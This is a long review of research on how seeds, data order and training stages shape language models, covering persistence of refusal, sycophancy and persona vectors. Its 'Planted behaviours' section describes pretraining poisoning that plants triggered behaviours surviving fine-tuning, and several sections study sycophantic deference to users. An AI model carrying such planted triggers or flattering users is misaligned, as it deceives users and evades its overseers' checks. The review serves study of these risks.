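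If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105 nats. The measured value of 0.0082 suggests that either source is enough to separate the runs and that the other then adds little. But five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the variances could still add.

The difference in loss between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 0.012 nats, more than twice the 0.0044-nat advantage that Chen and colleagues found after reordering their data. Their models were five times as large and trained on 500 times as much distinct text, so their losses may vary less between seeds, but the comparison is still a good reason to want more than one pair of long runs.

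### How much the predictions disagree

Kim and colleagues also combined the predictions of K models that differed only in their seeds. They averaged the models' logits, which here are the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant, and not the probabilities themselves. The combined model then gives token x after context c the probability

$$\bar q(x|c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\prod_{i=1}^{K}q_i(x|c)^{1/K},\qquad Z(c)=\sum_x\prod_{i=1}^{K}q_i(x|c)^{1/K}$$

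where Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking minus the logarithm, the combined model's loss on any token is the average of the separate models' losses plus ln Z(c). A geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary mean, so Z(c) is at most 1 and its logarithm is never positive. Averaged over contexts, the gain is

$$\frac1K\sum_i L(q_i)-L(\bar q)=-\sum_c p(c)\ln Z(c)=\sum_c p(c)\,\frac1K\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar q(\cdot|c)\,\|\,q_i(\cdot|c)\big)$$

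The improvement from combining the models therefore equals their average divergence from the combined prediction. It directly measures how much they disagree, and in any given context it doesn't depend on which token came next. Averaging probabilities instead also never gives a higher loss than the models' average loss, but the improvement then depends on how much the models disagree about the token that came next.

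The two models from the beginning gave "the" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.789, where the true value was 0.7, and both had a loss of about 0.6326 nats. Their combined model gives "the" a probability of 0.703 and has a loss of 0.6109, almost exactly the entropy. The gain of 0.0217 nats is large because one model's probability was too low and the other's too high, whereas combining two models with the same error would have gained nothing.

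In the experiment, a single model had a loss of 3.57 nats per token, and the loss of K models combined fell towards an estimated limit of 3.34 as K grew. The disagreement is the difference, about 0.23 nats per token, or 28 times the standard deviation of the models' losses. The gap to the limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, so combining two models should achieve about half of the total reduction in loss. For small differences, the divergence between two models is four times their divergence from the combination of the two, so it is very roughly 0.46 nats per token.

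Models from ordinary pretraining probably disagree less than these, which trained on very little text. When Kim and colleagues doubled the number of repetitions and halved the weight decay, the loss of a single model rose to 3.71 nats, while the limit for many models combined fell to 3.27. The gap between the two, which measures the disagreement, nearly doubled to 0.44 nats. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from each model overfitting the same text in its own way, which is less likely when a model mostly sees fresh text.

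Combining models works only if they train separately. In an early test, ten models trained jointly as parts of one combined model beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. Gradient starvation would explain this result, because the parts share one error, and once some of them reduce it, the others have less left to correct. Models that train separately each have their own error to correct.

Kim and colleagues then trained a new model with 300 million weights on a mixture of the original text and text generated by eight earlier models. Its loss was 3.36, against 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. The same network could therefore reach a lower-loss solution than ordinary training had found. Combining seeds explains only part of the improvement, since text generated by a single model was enough to bring a new one to 3.43.

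### Four phases of agreement

Fehlauer and colleagues tracked the divergence between seeds throughout the training of Pythia models. They used five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found four phases.

Until about step 16, the models agree because they still give every token nearly the same probability. From step 16 to step 256, they learn how common each token is and predict these frequencies in any context. They all learn the same frequencies, so they become much more alike. From step 256 to about step 2,000, they begin to use the context, and the divergence between seeds rises sharply. After that, the seeds slowly become more alike again.

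This slow reconvergence starts at about the time the models get better at using distant context, an improvement that researchers associate with the induction circuit. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the circuit may also stabilise training, but so far the only evidence is that the two changes coincide.

Larger models reconverged faster. The smallest ones hardly reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. At 410 million weights, the five seeds included one of the two runs with sudden jumps in loss, so normal runs of that size probably agree more closely than the published average suggests.

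Agreement also depended on the kind of word. The models stayed fairly close when the next token was common or a function word such as "the" or "of", and disagreed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. When the next token was rare, they ended further apart than they had started, though they had agreed at the start only because untrained models treat all tokens alike. One would expect this divergence from training with log loss, since a model gets few chances to correct its predictions about rare words.

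The sample was only 4,662 tokens, but a test with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gave a broadly similar pattern. MultiBERT, a family of models trained to fill in hidden words, also showed a similar pattern in the later phases that its checkpoints cover. The reconvergence is evidence against strong path dependence in the predictions of larger models, at least for common words. How far it would continue in models with billions of weights is unknown.

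### Similar scores from different answers

Most of the seeds in that comparison come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to the five original Pythia models of the same sizes. Each size now has ten runs, each trained for 143,000 steps on about 300 billion tokens.

Models trained with different seeds improved at about the same times and reached similar benchmark scores, except for the two runs with jumps in loss. Simple classifiers also extracted information about grammar and meaning from the models' representations about equally well across seeds. These classifiers test whether the information is present, not which circuits use it, so models with similar results could still work differently.

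The individual answers varied more than the scores. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. On two science tests, the agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four options chosen equally often, p_e is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

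They also compared each run's checkpoints with its own final answers. At step 10,000, or 7% of the way through training, this agreement was also about 0.5, so a model's current answers predicted its final ones about as well as another seed's finished model did. After that, the run's own checkpoints predicted them better. The answers to Hebbar and Hubinger's two questions about prediction therefore change even within a single run.

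Disagreement on single questions can make benchmark scores unreliable. Suppose two equally capable models take a test of 1,000 questions, and on 250 of them exactly one of the two models is right. If chance decides which one, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √250, or about 16 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points. A gap of 2 or 3 points would be unremarkable.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that changing the initial weights or data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Papers on new architectures often claim improvements of about 2% at this scale, so a single run per architecture cannot confirm them.

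Whole abilities may also depend on chance. Allen-Zhu gives the example of questions that require chaining several facts. If the training data contain one-step and three-step questions but no two-step ones, a model may or may not learn to answer the three-step questions after very long training. The ability appears more reliably when intermediate examples are plentiful. Seeds should therefore matter most for abilities that the data support poorly, much as they matter most for rare words.

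Measurements of social bias also vary between seeds, but they are hard to interpret. The Pythia models developed a strong preference for male words between steps 100 and 1,000, at about the time they learned grammatical gender. After that, scores on the bias tests differed widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this spread comes from unreliable tests rather than from such large differences between the models.

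Other regularities of training seem to hold whatever the seed. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, asked which kinds of text move a model's weights towards their final values θ*. For the batch at step t, they define this contribution as

$$C_t=\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

which is positive if the step brings the weights closer to where they end up. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and scientific and technical text relatively more later. The change was broadly consistent across 18 combinations of model size, initial weights and data order, including runs in which only the initial weights or only the data order differed.

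Each run was compared with its own final weights, so this result shows that the runs follow a similar schedule, but not that they end at similar weights. The result is also least certain early in training. Nishida and colleagues had to estimate the contributions of single examples from saved checkpoints. In a small model where they could check these estimates against more exact values, the correlation was 0.62 early in training and 0.95 late.

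The text a model generates can also reveal its seed. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that they could tell which of several models wrote a text even when the models had trained on exactly the same data. Different seeds could be enough to make models distinguishable. The differences need not be important, since slight preferences among equally good words, added up over many sentences, could identify a model.

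Much less is known about how models pretrained with different seeds behave on inputs unlike their training data. Most of the early evidence comes from fine-tuning. Van der Wal and colleagues cite several fine-tuning studies, including one by McCoy and colleagues, in which slight changes in the random choices led to substantially different outcomes. Fine-tuning datasets are usually small and leave more of a model's behavior undetermined than a pretraining corpus does, so models pretrained with different seeds may not differ as much.

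### When the outcome is fixed

Two runs with different seeds differ from the first step. To find out when a single run commits itself to one solution, researchers use branching experiments. Like branch-and-hold, these continue training from two copies of one checkpoint, but with a different data order for each copy. At the end of training, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between the copies' final weights θ and θ′. The barrier is

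$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha L(\theta)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

If B is close to zero, the two solutions have linear mode connectivity, and researchers usually treat them as lying in the same basin, a single region of low loss. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments of this kind by Frankle, Fort and their colleagues. Copies made very early in training ended up in different basins, while copies made after an early unstable period ended up in the same one, even though they saw the data in different orders.

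Two networks can compute the same thing despite a barrier between them. For example, the two solutions of the toy network with loss (ab − 1)² are separated by a barrier, yet both multiply their input by 1. A different order of the neurons can also create a barrier, so researchers try to match up the neurons of the two networks and then measure the barrier again.

Different data orders keep pushing the copies apart for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues removed this effect by giving both copies exactly the same batches, and changed the weights of one copy at a single moment. In a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier at the end. The same change had much less effect after only 0.5% of training, while the learning rate was still rising. Halfway through, only a very large change, equal to 10% of the size of the initial weights,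 still produced a barrier.

Matching up the neurons did not lower these barriers, although the matching method does not always find the best arrangement. Networks separated by larger barriers also had more dissimilar representations, so the copies had probably learned somewhat different functions. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly, but no setting Kwok and colleagues tried removed the early sensitivity.

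Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, got similar results with two image networks and an even smaller change to the weights. In one network, changing the weights before about step 2,500 led to a barrier and many different answers on test pictures, while later changes had little effect. The other network reached this turning point between steps 100 and 500. After it, each network kept changing but within a much narrower range, as measured by how a training step on one picture affects the predictions for others.

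These results fit a limited kind of path dependence. Tiny random differences early in training determine which of many solutions a network reaches, and the outcome is nearly fixed long before the network has finished learning. But the solutions usually perform about equally well, so the experiments don't show that early differences can leave a network stuck with a bad one. Even networks without a barrier between them can give different answers on individual examples.

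None of these branching experiments covers pretraining a large language model from random weights, but Kim and colleagues provide indirect evidence. When they averaged the weights of two separately pretrained models, the average score on three benchmarks fell to 35.4%, close to the 33% or so expected from guessing. Averaging their logits gave 60.4%. Separate pretraining runs evidently end up in different basins. Runs with the same initial weights must also diverge considerably, because combining models that differed only in data order gave most of the gain that came from combining models with entirely different seeds.

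Copies made after pretraining gave the opposite result. Kim and colleagues further trained eight copies of a finished model with 3 billion weights on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Averaging the copies' weights gave a score of 41.3%, slightly better than the 40.6% from averaging their logits. The basin must therefore have become fixed between random weights and the finished model. Training copies of a language model from successive checkpoints of one pretraining run, then averaging their weights, would show when.

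Language models fine-tuned with different random choices can reach different basins, whereas image models mostly stay in one, a discovery Kwok and colleagues credit to Juneja and colleagues. Kwok and colleagues then compared MultiBERT models fine-tuned after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest after the longest pretraining. In some cases, OLMo models fine-tuned on mathematics problems also became less stable with longer pretraining. Long pretraining can therefore determine which basin the pretrained model occupies without determining the outcome of fine-tuning.

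### How long the initial weights matter

Training can be very sensitive to a network's exact starting point and still erase the effect of broad features of it, such as the overall size of the initial weights. In the image classifiers that Das and colleagues trained, this size still had a strong effect after training with plain SGD and small steps, but little effect after training with Adam. The toy network with loss (ab − 1)² also illustrates their explanation.

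When gradient descent takes very small steps, a² and b² change at the same rate, −4ab(ab − 1), so the difference a² − b² never changes. A run that starts at (2, 0.1) ends near (2.06, 0.49), and one that starts at (0.5, 0.4) ends near (1.02, 0.98). Both have zero loss, but their final weights still depend on where they started. Weight decay removes this dependence because it shrinks both weights and therefore a² − b². Random batches also remove it if the steps are large enough, and so does Adam's separate step size for each weight.

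Das and colleagues estimate how far each process has advanced by adding up its effect over all steps. With learning rate η, batch size b and weight decay λ, the effect per step is proportional to η²/b for random batches, λη for weight decay and η for Adam. The table compares these sums with the remaining spread in test accuracy across initial sizes. The sums don't account for the learning rate decreasing during training.

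| SGD recipe | Process | Sum over training | Spread in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.001, b = 128, 300 passes | Random batches | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| The same, 5,000 passes | Random batches | 0.012 | about 26 points |
| η = 0.01, b = 16 | Random batches | 4.7 | 9.7 points |
| η = 0.01, b = 128, λ = 0.001 | Weight decay | 0.94 | 17.4 points |
| η = 0.01, b = 128, λ = 0.005 | Weight decay | 4.7 | under 1 point |

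Longer training did not help in the first recipe because the sum remained tiny. A sum of 4.7 from random batches left a much larger spread than the same sum from weight decay, so equal sums are not interchangeable. Das and colleagues present the sums as a way to organise the results, and have proved the relations only for simple linear networks.

The sums suggest that training a large language model removes most of the effect of initial size, though perhaps not all. With a weight decay of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and 100,000 steps, the sum for weight decay is 3, which lies between the last two rows. The sum for Adam is 30, lower than the sum of about 47 that still left a spread of 5.3 points in the image experiments with a batch size of 256. Nobody has tested whether the relation holds for text.

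Runs can still reach different solutions after training has erased the effect of the weights' initial size. Adam and weight decay both help to erase that effect, but in the experiments of Kwok and colleagues they made image networks more sensitive to small early changes. A training recipe can therefore make all its runs equally good while the solution each one reaches still depends on chance.

Finer traces of the initial weights may also survive. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers random strings of tokens and recorded which token each model rated most likely to come next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an unbiased model would choose any given token 0.002% of the time. An untrained GPT-2 model with 1.2 billion weights chose the same token for 6.35% of long strings. With another seed, the most common choice was a different token,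 at 10.2%. The effect was far weaker in a small model with the LLaMA-2 design, where no token was ever chosen more than 0.09% of the time.

The bias arises because common types of neuron pass on positive signals more strongly than negative ones. Their average output is then not zero, which gives every input a shared component. In a simplified network with ReLU neurons, this component makes the representations of two unrelated inputs similar, with a cosine of 1/π, or about 0.32. Attention in an untrained network roughly averages over the T tokens of a string, which keeps the shared component and cancels much of the rest. The similarity rises to

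$$\frac{T}{T+\pi-1}$$

or 0.98 for 128 tokens. The random initial weights determine the direction of the shared component, and therefore which tokens the model favours.

To see whether training removes the bias, Li and colleagues trained one small model for a single pass through a collection of web text. At each checkpoint they fed it random strings and measured activity at the 50 positions in its last hidden layer that had been most active before training. The correlation with the untrained model's activity was small but consistently higher than for a model that had started from other weights, although the two ranges overlapped. They used this difference to test whether one model descends from another, and report that the test can distinguish models that differ only in their initial weights, even after extensive training.

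Random strings of tokens almost never occur in real text, so a model can keep a faint preference on them with almost no increase in log loss. However, the measured trace of the seed is weak and was found in the activity of hidden units, so it does not imply that the seed leaves a lasting tendency in how the model responds to meaningful text.

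## Whether dispositions learned in pretraining last

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or agreeing with the user. It affects how the model responds to meaningful text, unlike a faint trace of the initial weights. Whether it lasts depends on later training, and researchers can test this in two ways.

One way to test whether a disposition lasts is to keep training the model on ordinary text. The log loss then penalises the disposition only where it makes predictions worse. Another way is to put the model through post-training, which usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning makes answers that earn a reward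 more likely.

Only the first test applies directly to a pure predictor, a model trained solely to predict. Most experiments use the second, because developers want to know how their chatbots will behave. The two tests can give different results. For example, ordinary web text contains few refusals, so further pretraining might weaken a habit of refusing that post-training would strengthen.

### The last text before post-training

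Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether the last text in pretraining affects how much of its refusal behaviour a model later loses. They made six copies of an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint taken after 49 billion tokens and trained each on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the earlier total, from a different source. The sources were two kinds of web text, discussions of norms and AI behaviour, mathematics, synthetic educational text, and safety text that presented harmful requests with unsafe draft answers, then criticised or revised the drafts.

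All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, followed by the same DPO for helpfulness. After fine-tuning, the copy with ordinary web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. DPO reduced both refusal rates by different amounts. The table gives the average drop over three seeds, in percentage points.

| Set of harmful requests | Loss after web text | Loss after safety text | Difference |
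|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The average difference had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Only the post-training varied between seeds, so this figure excludes chance differences from the last stretch of pretraining. But the effect also appeared in a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, which lost 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task gave a similar result for the OLMo copies, which learned the task equally well. The web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1.

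The safety copy did more than imitate refusals, since the text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but did little to protect refusal. The mathematics and the second kind of web text did not protect it. The educational text partly protected it, and after DPO the educational copy's refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety copy's, so the effect may not require safety content.

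It is also unclear how much safer the protected model was. It refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse.

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing a pure predictor when they varied the order of the text. Two further copies trained on the same safety text and the same web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. With the safety text last, DPO lowered refusal by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three sets, an average of 20.9. With the safety text first, it lowered refusal by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, an average of 35.9, which is slightly more than the drop in the copy given only ordinary web text. So a further 500 million tokens of web text was enough to undo the protection, although the safety text may have had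 other effects that the refusal tests did not detect.

The protection also weakened when the safety text made up a smaller share of training. It was 9.1 points when the 500 million tokens of safety text came after 49 billion other tokens, 3.0 points after 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5), and 0.5 points after 4 trillion. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none.

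The result at 4 trillion tokens has another possible explanation. After DPO, the web copy from that checkpoint still refused 85.1% of the harmful requests on average. It lost at most 14.9 points, so there was much less loss for the safety text to prevent. In any case, 500 million tokens are only 0.0125% of 4 trillion, and annealing can take up a far larger share of pretraining.

### Starting safety training early or late

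Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the point in pretraining at which safety material first appeared. Their models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety material was made from harmful web pages. Some pages were rewritten to explain the danger, some were turned into conversations in which a model refuses a request, and others were given a special marker for harmful content. Maini and colleagues had developed these methods in 2025 and applied them from the start of training. Sam and colleagues compared that approach with starting after 20% or 60% of the tokens, using only harmless text until then. A fourth model trained on harmless text throughout.

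With ordinary sampling, the models that started at 20% or 60% complied least often with harmful prompts, both before and after instruction tuning. The model that had seen only harmless text was the least safe before instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety, the model that started at 20% did best.

The earliest start worked best with a different way of generating answers, which considers several continuations at once and discards those after which the model is most likely to predict the harmful-content marker. An early start also helped a simple classifier separate harmful from harmless text using the model's internal representations.

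Sam and colleagues suggest that introducing safety material too early may interfere with basic learning. Their capability tests do not support this, since the model that received safety material from the start (0%) had the highest average score, 37.2%, against 36.7% for a start at 20% and 35.6% for a start at 60%. They also argue that timing must matter separately from amount, because more safety material did not always make models safer. But a later start always meant less safety material, so a moderate amount could be best regardless of timing. Differences between training runs could also explain part of the pattern, because the variation they report for ordinary sampling seems to come from repeated sampling of answers, not from repeated training runs.

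The more important limitation for persistence is that every model kept receiving the safety material once it had started. Even the model that started at 60% received it throughout the last 240 billion tokens. The experiment therefore can't show whether an early disposition would survive a long stretch of ordinary text. The results do count against a strong version of primacy, the idea that the earliest material has the most lasting influence. If the first fifth of training had an especially lasting effect on behaviour, the model that started at 0% should also have done best under ordinary sampling, but it didn't.

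Lu and colleagues' order experiment is better evidence on this point, because both copies received the same amount of each kind of text. It suggests that more recent text has more influence, but only for a model early in pretraining and only for two adjacent stretches of 500 million tokens. A larger test would give models the same safety material in the first, middle or last fifth of a full run. Models that received it early would also have more time to lose its effects, so a separate group would have to receive equal amounts of ordinary text after the safety material.

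### Planted behaviours

An attacker can plant a behaviour in a model by adding documents to its training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested four such behaviours in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. Three of them measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and DPO when the planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. The simplest, which makes the model useless on demand, survived when they made up 0.001%.

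These figures concern post-training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence on how long a planted behaviour lasts when a model continues training on clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and needed nearly the same number of planted documents throughout. The largest dataset has about 43 times as much text as the smallest, so a model trained on it sees far more clean text between planted documents. If clean text quickly erased the behaviour, we would expect larger datasets to need more planted documents. However, larger models may also learn more from each document, which could make up for faster erasure.

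A behaviour that is present at the end of such a run may still be fading. If 100 planted documents are at random positions, on average only about 1% of training follows the last one, or about 2.6 billion tokens in a run of 260 billion. A behaviour that lost half its strength with every 10 billion tokens free of planted documents would still have 84% of its strength at that point, but only 0.1% after 100 billion such tokens. To measure the rate of decay, researchers have to stop adding the documents well before the end and test the behaviour at successive checkpoints from then on.

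Training on clean text may also do little to remove a planted behaviour. If the behaviour appears only after an unusual phrase that never occurs in the clean text, it does not raise the loss on that text.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers have followed sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or adopt their views, through many stages of training. Part of it is already present after pretraining, although researchers often attribute it to preference training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

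Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, each consisting of a base model (one that has finished pretraining but not begun post-training) and its later versions. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". For a model that prefers answer a, they measured its lead over the suggested answer x, and how much the suggestion s reduced that lead:

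$$\text{gap}_0=\ln p(a)-\ln p(x),\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\big[\ln p(a|s)-\ln p(x|s)\big]$$

A model can switch to a suggested answer only if the suggestion shifts its preference by at least the original gap between the two answers. Post-training made models firmer in their original answers, which widens that gap, so a model may switch less often even though suggestions influence it as much as before. Yao and colleagues found that suggestions already influenced every base model, and that a professor's claim influenced them more than one from an unreliable source.

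Deferring to an opinion stated in the text can improve a pure predictor's predictions. Suppose the model assigns A three times the probability of B, and the sentence "I think the answer is B" occurs four times as often in texts that go on to give B as in texts that go on to give A. After that sentence, the best prediction is B, at odds of 4 to 3. In log-odds, the sentence shifts the prediction towards B by ln 4, or 1.39, which exceeds A's initial lead of ln 3, or 1.10. Log loss therefore favours this kind of deference as long as such text remains in the data, regardless of when the model first learned it.

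The tendency to give way in conversation seems to come from post-training. When the user objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned its answer more often than its base model did, even when comparing answers held equally firmly.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for the model components responsible for deference to misleading hints. They tested four kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and a false earlier answer attributed to the model. In three of the five models, eight attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Resetting these heads to their activity without the hint reversed 69–92% of the answers the hints had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

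To test whether post-training had built this mechanism, Gupta and colleagues copied some of these heads' weights from base models into post-trained ones. The post-trained models followed hints about as often as before, so differences in those weights do not explain why base and post-trained models behave differently. But the test did not cover all of the heads' weights, and the heads still received their inputs from post-trained layers. The circuit played only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

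Post-training affected when models used the circuit. Most base models followed hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answered correctly, so there were few right answers for a hint to overturn. Fine-tuning one base model on about 200 general examples of an assistant's answers, none containing hints, made it follow hints in chat format as often as a fully fine-tuned model. A disposition can therefore seem to appear in post-training when the model already had it in another format.

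The amount of sycophancy at each stage depends heavily on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it in three open models. For OLMo 3, with 7 billion weights, they found these percentages:

| Test | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer for a wrong one | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
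| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across all three models, the fine-tuned checkpoints already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score measured after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause. However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during DPO. A rate of 79.6% cannot double, so the two studies must be measuring different behaviour. Overall scores and the existence of a shared circuit cannot show whether a model remains sycophantic on the same questions.

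### Which questions a model gives way on

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether dispositions learned in pretraining last, using 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, 504 of them from pretraining. For each of 240 short accounts of moral choices, they wrote a first verdict on the model's behalf, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had a user disagree. They measured how much the disagreement raised the log-odds that the model would abandon the verdict, compared with a neutral remark. The resulting numbers, one per account, form what they call an item map, which shows the accounts on which a model is most vulnerable to pressure. The map describes the model's behaviour and does not identify parts of the network.

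They then used the map from an early checkpoint to predict the finished model's map. Two maps might match merely because both models are unsure about the same accounts, so Huang and Cai first made a prediction from the early checkpoint's answers without pressure. They measured how much adding its map improved this prediction on accounts they had held back:

$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error with answers and map}}{\text{squared error with answers alone}}$$

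If the answers alone leave an error of 100 and adding the map lowers it to 85, I is 0.15. A value of 0 means the map does not lower the error, and 1 means it removes all of it.

In OLMo-3 with 7 billion weights, the pretraining checkpoints never exceeded 0.15. The released model has two main versions, one of which reasons at length before answering. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version reached 0.89 and the other 0.53. After DPO, they reached 0.91 and 0.92. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO thus largely determined which questions the finished models gave way on.

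The pattern was also unstable during pretraining. In the open model families OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3, neighbouring checkpoints had median values of only 0.01 to 0.13. K2-Horizon, another open family, was an exception, with medians of 0.60 and 0.43 at its two sizes during the later part of pretraining. Even in K2-Horizon, the map from before post-training predicted little of the finished model's map.

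Despite these low values, something may carry over from pretraining. At some pretraining checkpoints, the answers without pressure explained 30–45% of the variation in the finished model's map. The formula excludes this part because it could reflect which accounts are difficult for the model rather than how it responds to disagreement.

The map also survived some kinds of post-training better than others. Five versions of OLMo-3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and the base model's map predicted theirs with values of 0.33 to 0.94. The large changes came in versions that first went through supervised fine-tuning. This stage usually minimises log loss, as pretraining does, but on example answers instead of general text. A new dataset may therefore displace an old pattern more than a new objective does, or reinforcement learning may have changed these models less overall.

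The total amount of giving way also changed with the training data. When a late part of OLMo-3's pretraining introduced text with instructions, the extra probability of abandoning a verdict under disagreement rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps, before any preference training.

Huang and Cai found that most base models already abandoned an answer under pressure in conversation, whereas Yao and colleagues found little of this behaviour before post-training. The results may differ because Huang and Cai supplied the first answer, while Yao and colleagues let the model choose it. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 abandoned the supplied answer 46% of the time even after a neutral remark, so it held that answer only weakly.

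### Tendencies and aims

Refusal and sycophancy are tendencies to give certain kinds of answers, and the experiments on them measured how often models gave those answers. Even a lasting effect in these experiments would not show that an aim had survived. That would require further evidence, such as a model choosing different actions in different situations because they lead to the same result.

Research on how models represent characters comes somewhat closer to studying aims. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied four traits in OLMo-3: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor. At 17 pretraining checkpoints, they had the model write about a character with each trait and a character with the opposite trait. A trait's persona vector is the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two kinds of text.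 Adding this vector to the model's activity makes its text show more of the trait.

Vectors extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining already worked, and vectors from early checkpoints still changed the behaviour of the fully post-trained model. But most of their direction changed during the rest of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end, which is still far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.016.

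Ordinary text describes cruel and flattering characters throughout pretraining, so a model needs to represent them to predict that text well. The early vectors may therefore have remained useful without any protection from having formed first. The vector for evil shows that a model can represent a character who seeks to harm or manipulate people, but not that the model itself pursues that aim.

Some tendencies that last through pretraining make a model's behaviour depend more on its prompt. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) compared how often models denied having conscious states under five framings of the question. In an untrained OLMo model, the highest and lowest denial rates differed by 0.4 percentage points. From the first billion tokens onwards, the difference stayed between 31.6 and 50.4 points, and it was 43.2 points after 4 trillion tokens. The model kept its tendency to fit its answer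 to the framing and did not develop a stable account of itself.

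## What this means for hidden aims in a predictor

A hidden aim is an outcome that a network works towards without revealing it in training. According to one argument, a network trained only on log loss cannot have such an aim. Each context in the data has a single best prediction, so an aim that changes the predictions raises the loss, and training should remove it.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, develops this argument for a new kind of predictor that would estimate the probability that a statement is true. It would learn from much the same text as a language model, but each passage would be labelled as either somebody's claim or an established fact. Its training objective has a single minimum, the Bayesian posterior, and does not depend on what happens after the predictor gives its answers.

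The proposal does not cover ordinary language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that text pretraining already gives models implicit goals, because they learn to imitate people. But ordinary pretraining, like the proposed training, scores a model only on its predictions, so the question of what imperfect training leaves behind applies to both.

Bengio and colleagues assume that training converges to the posterior, meaning that noticeable errors become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask. If it does, and if the posterior is safe to deploy, the finished system is safe whatever path training took. But networks in several of the earlier experiments stayed in worse solutions for as long as anyone trained them. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a second argument that covers every step of training, including steps where the predictor is still far from the posterior.

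### A bound on dangerous predictors

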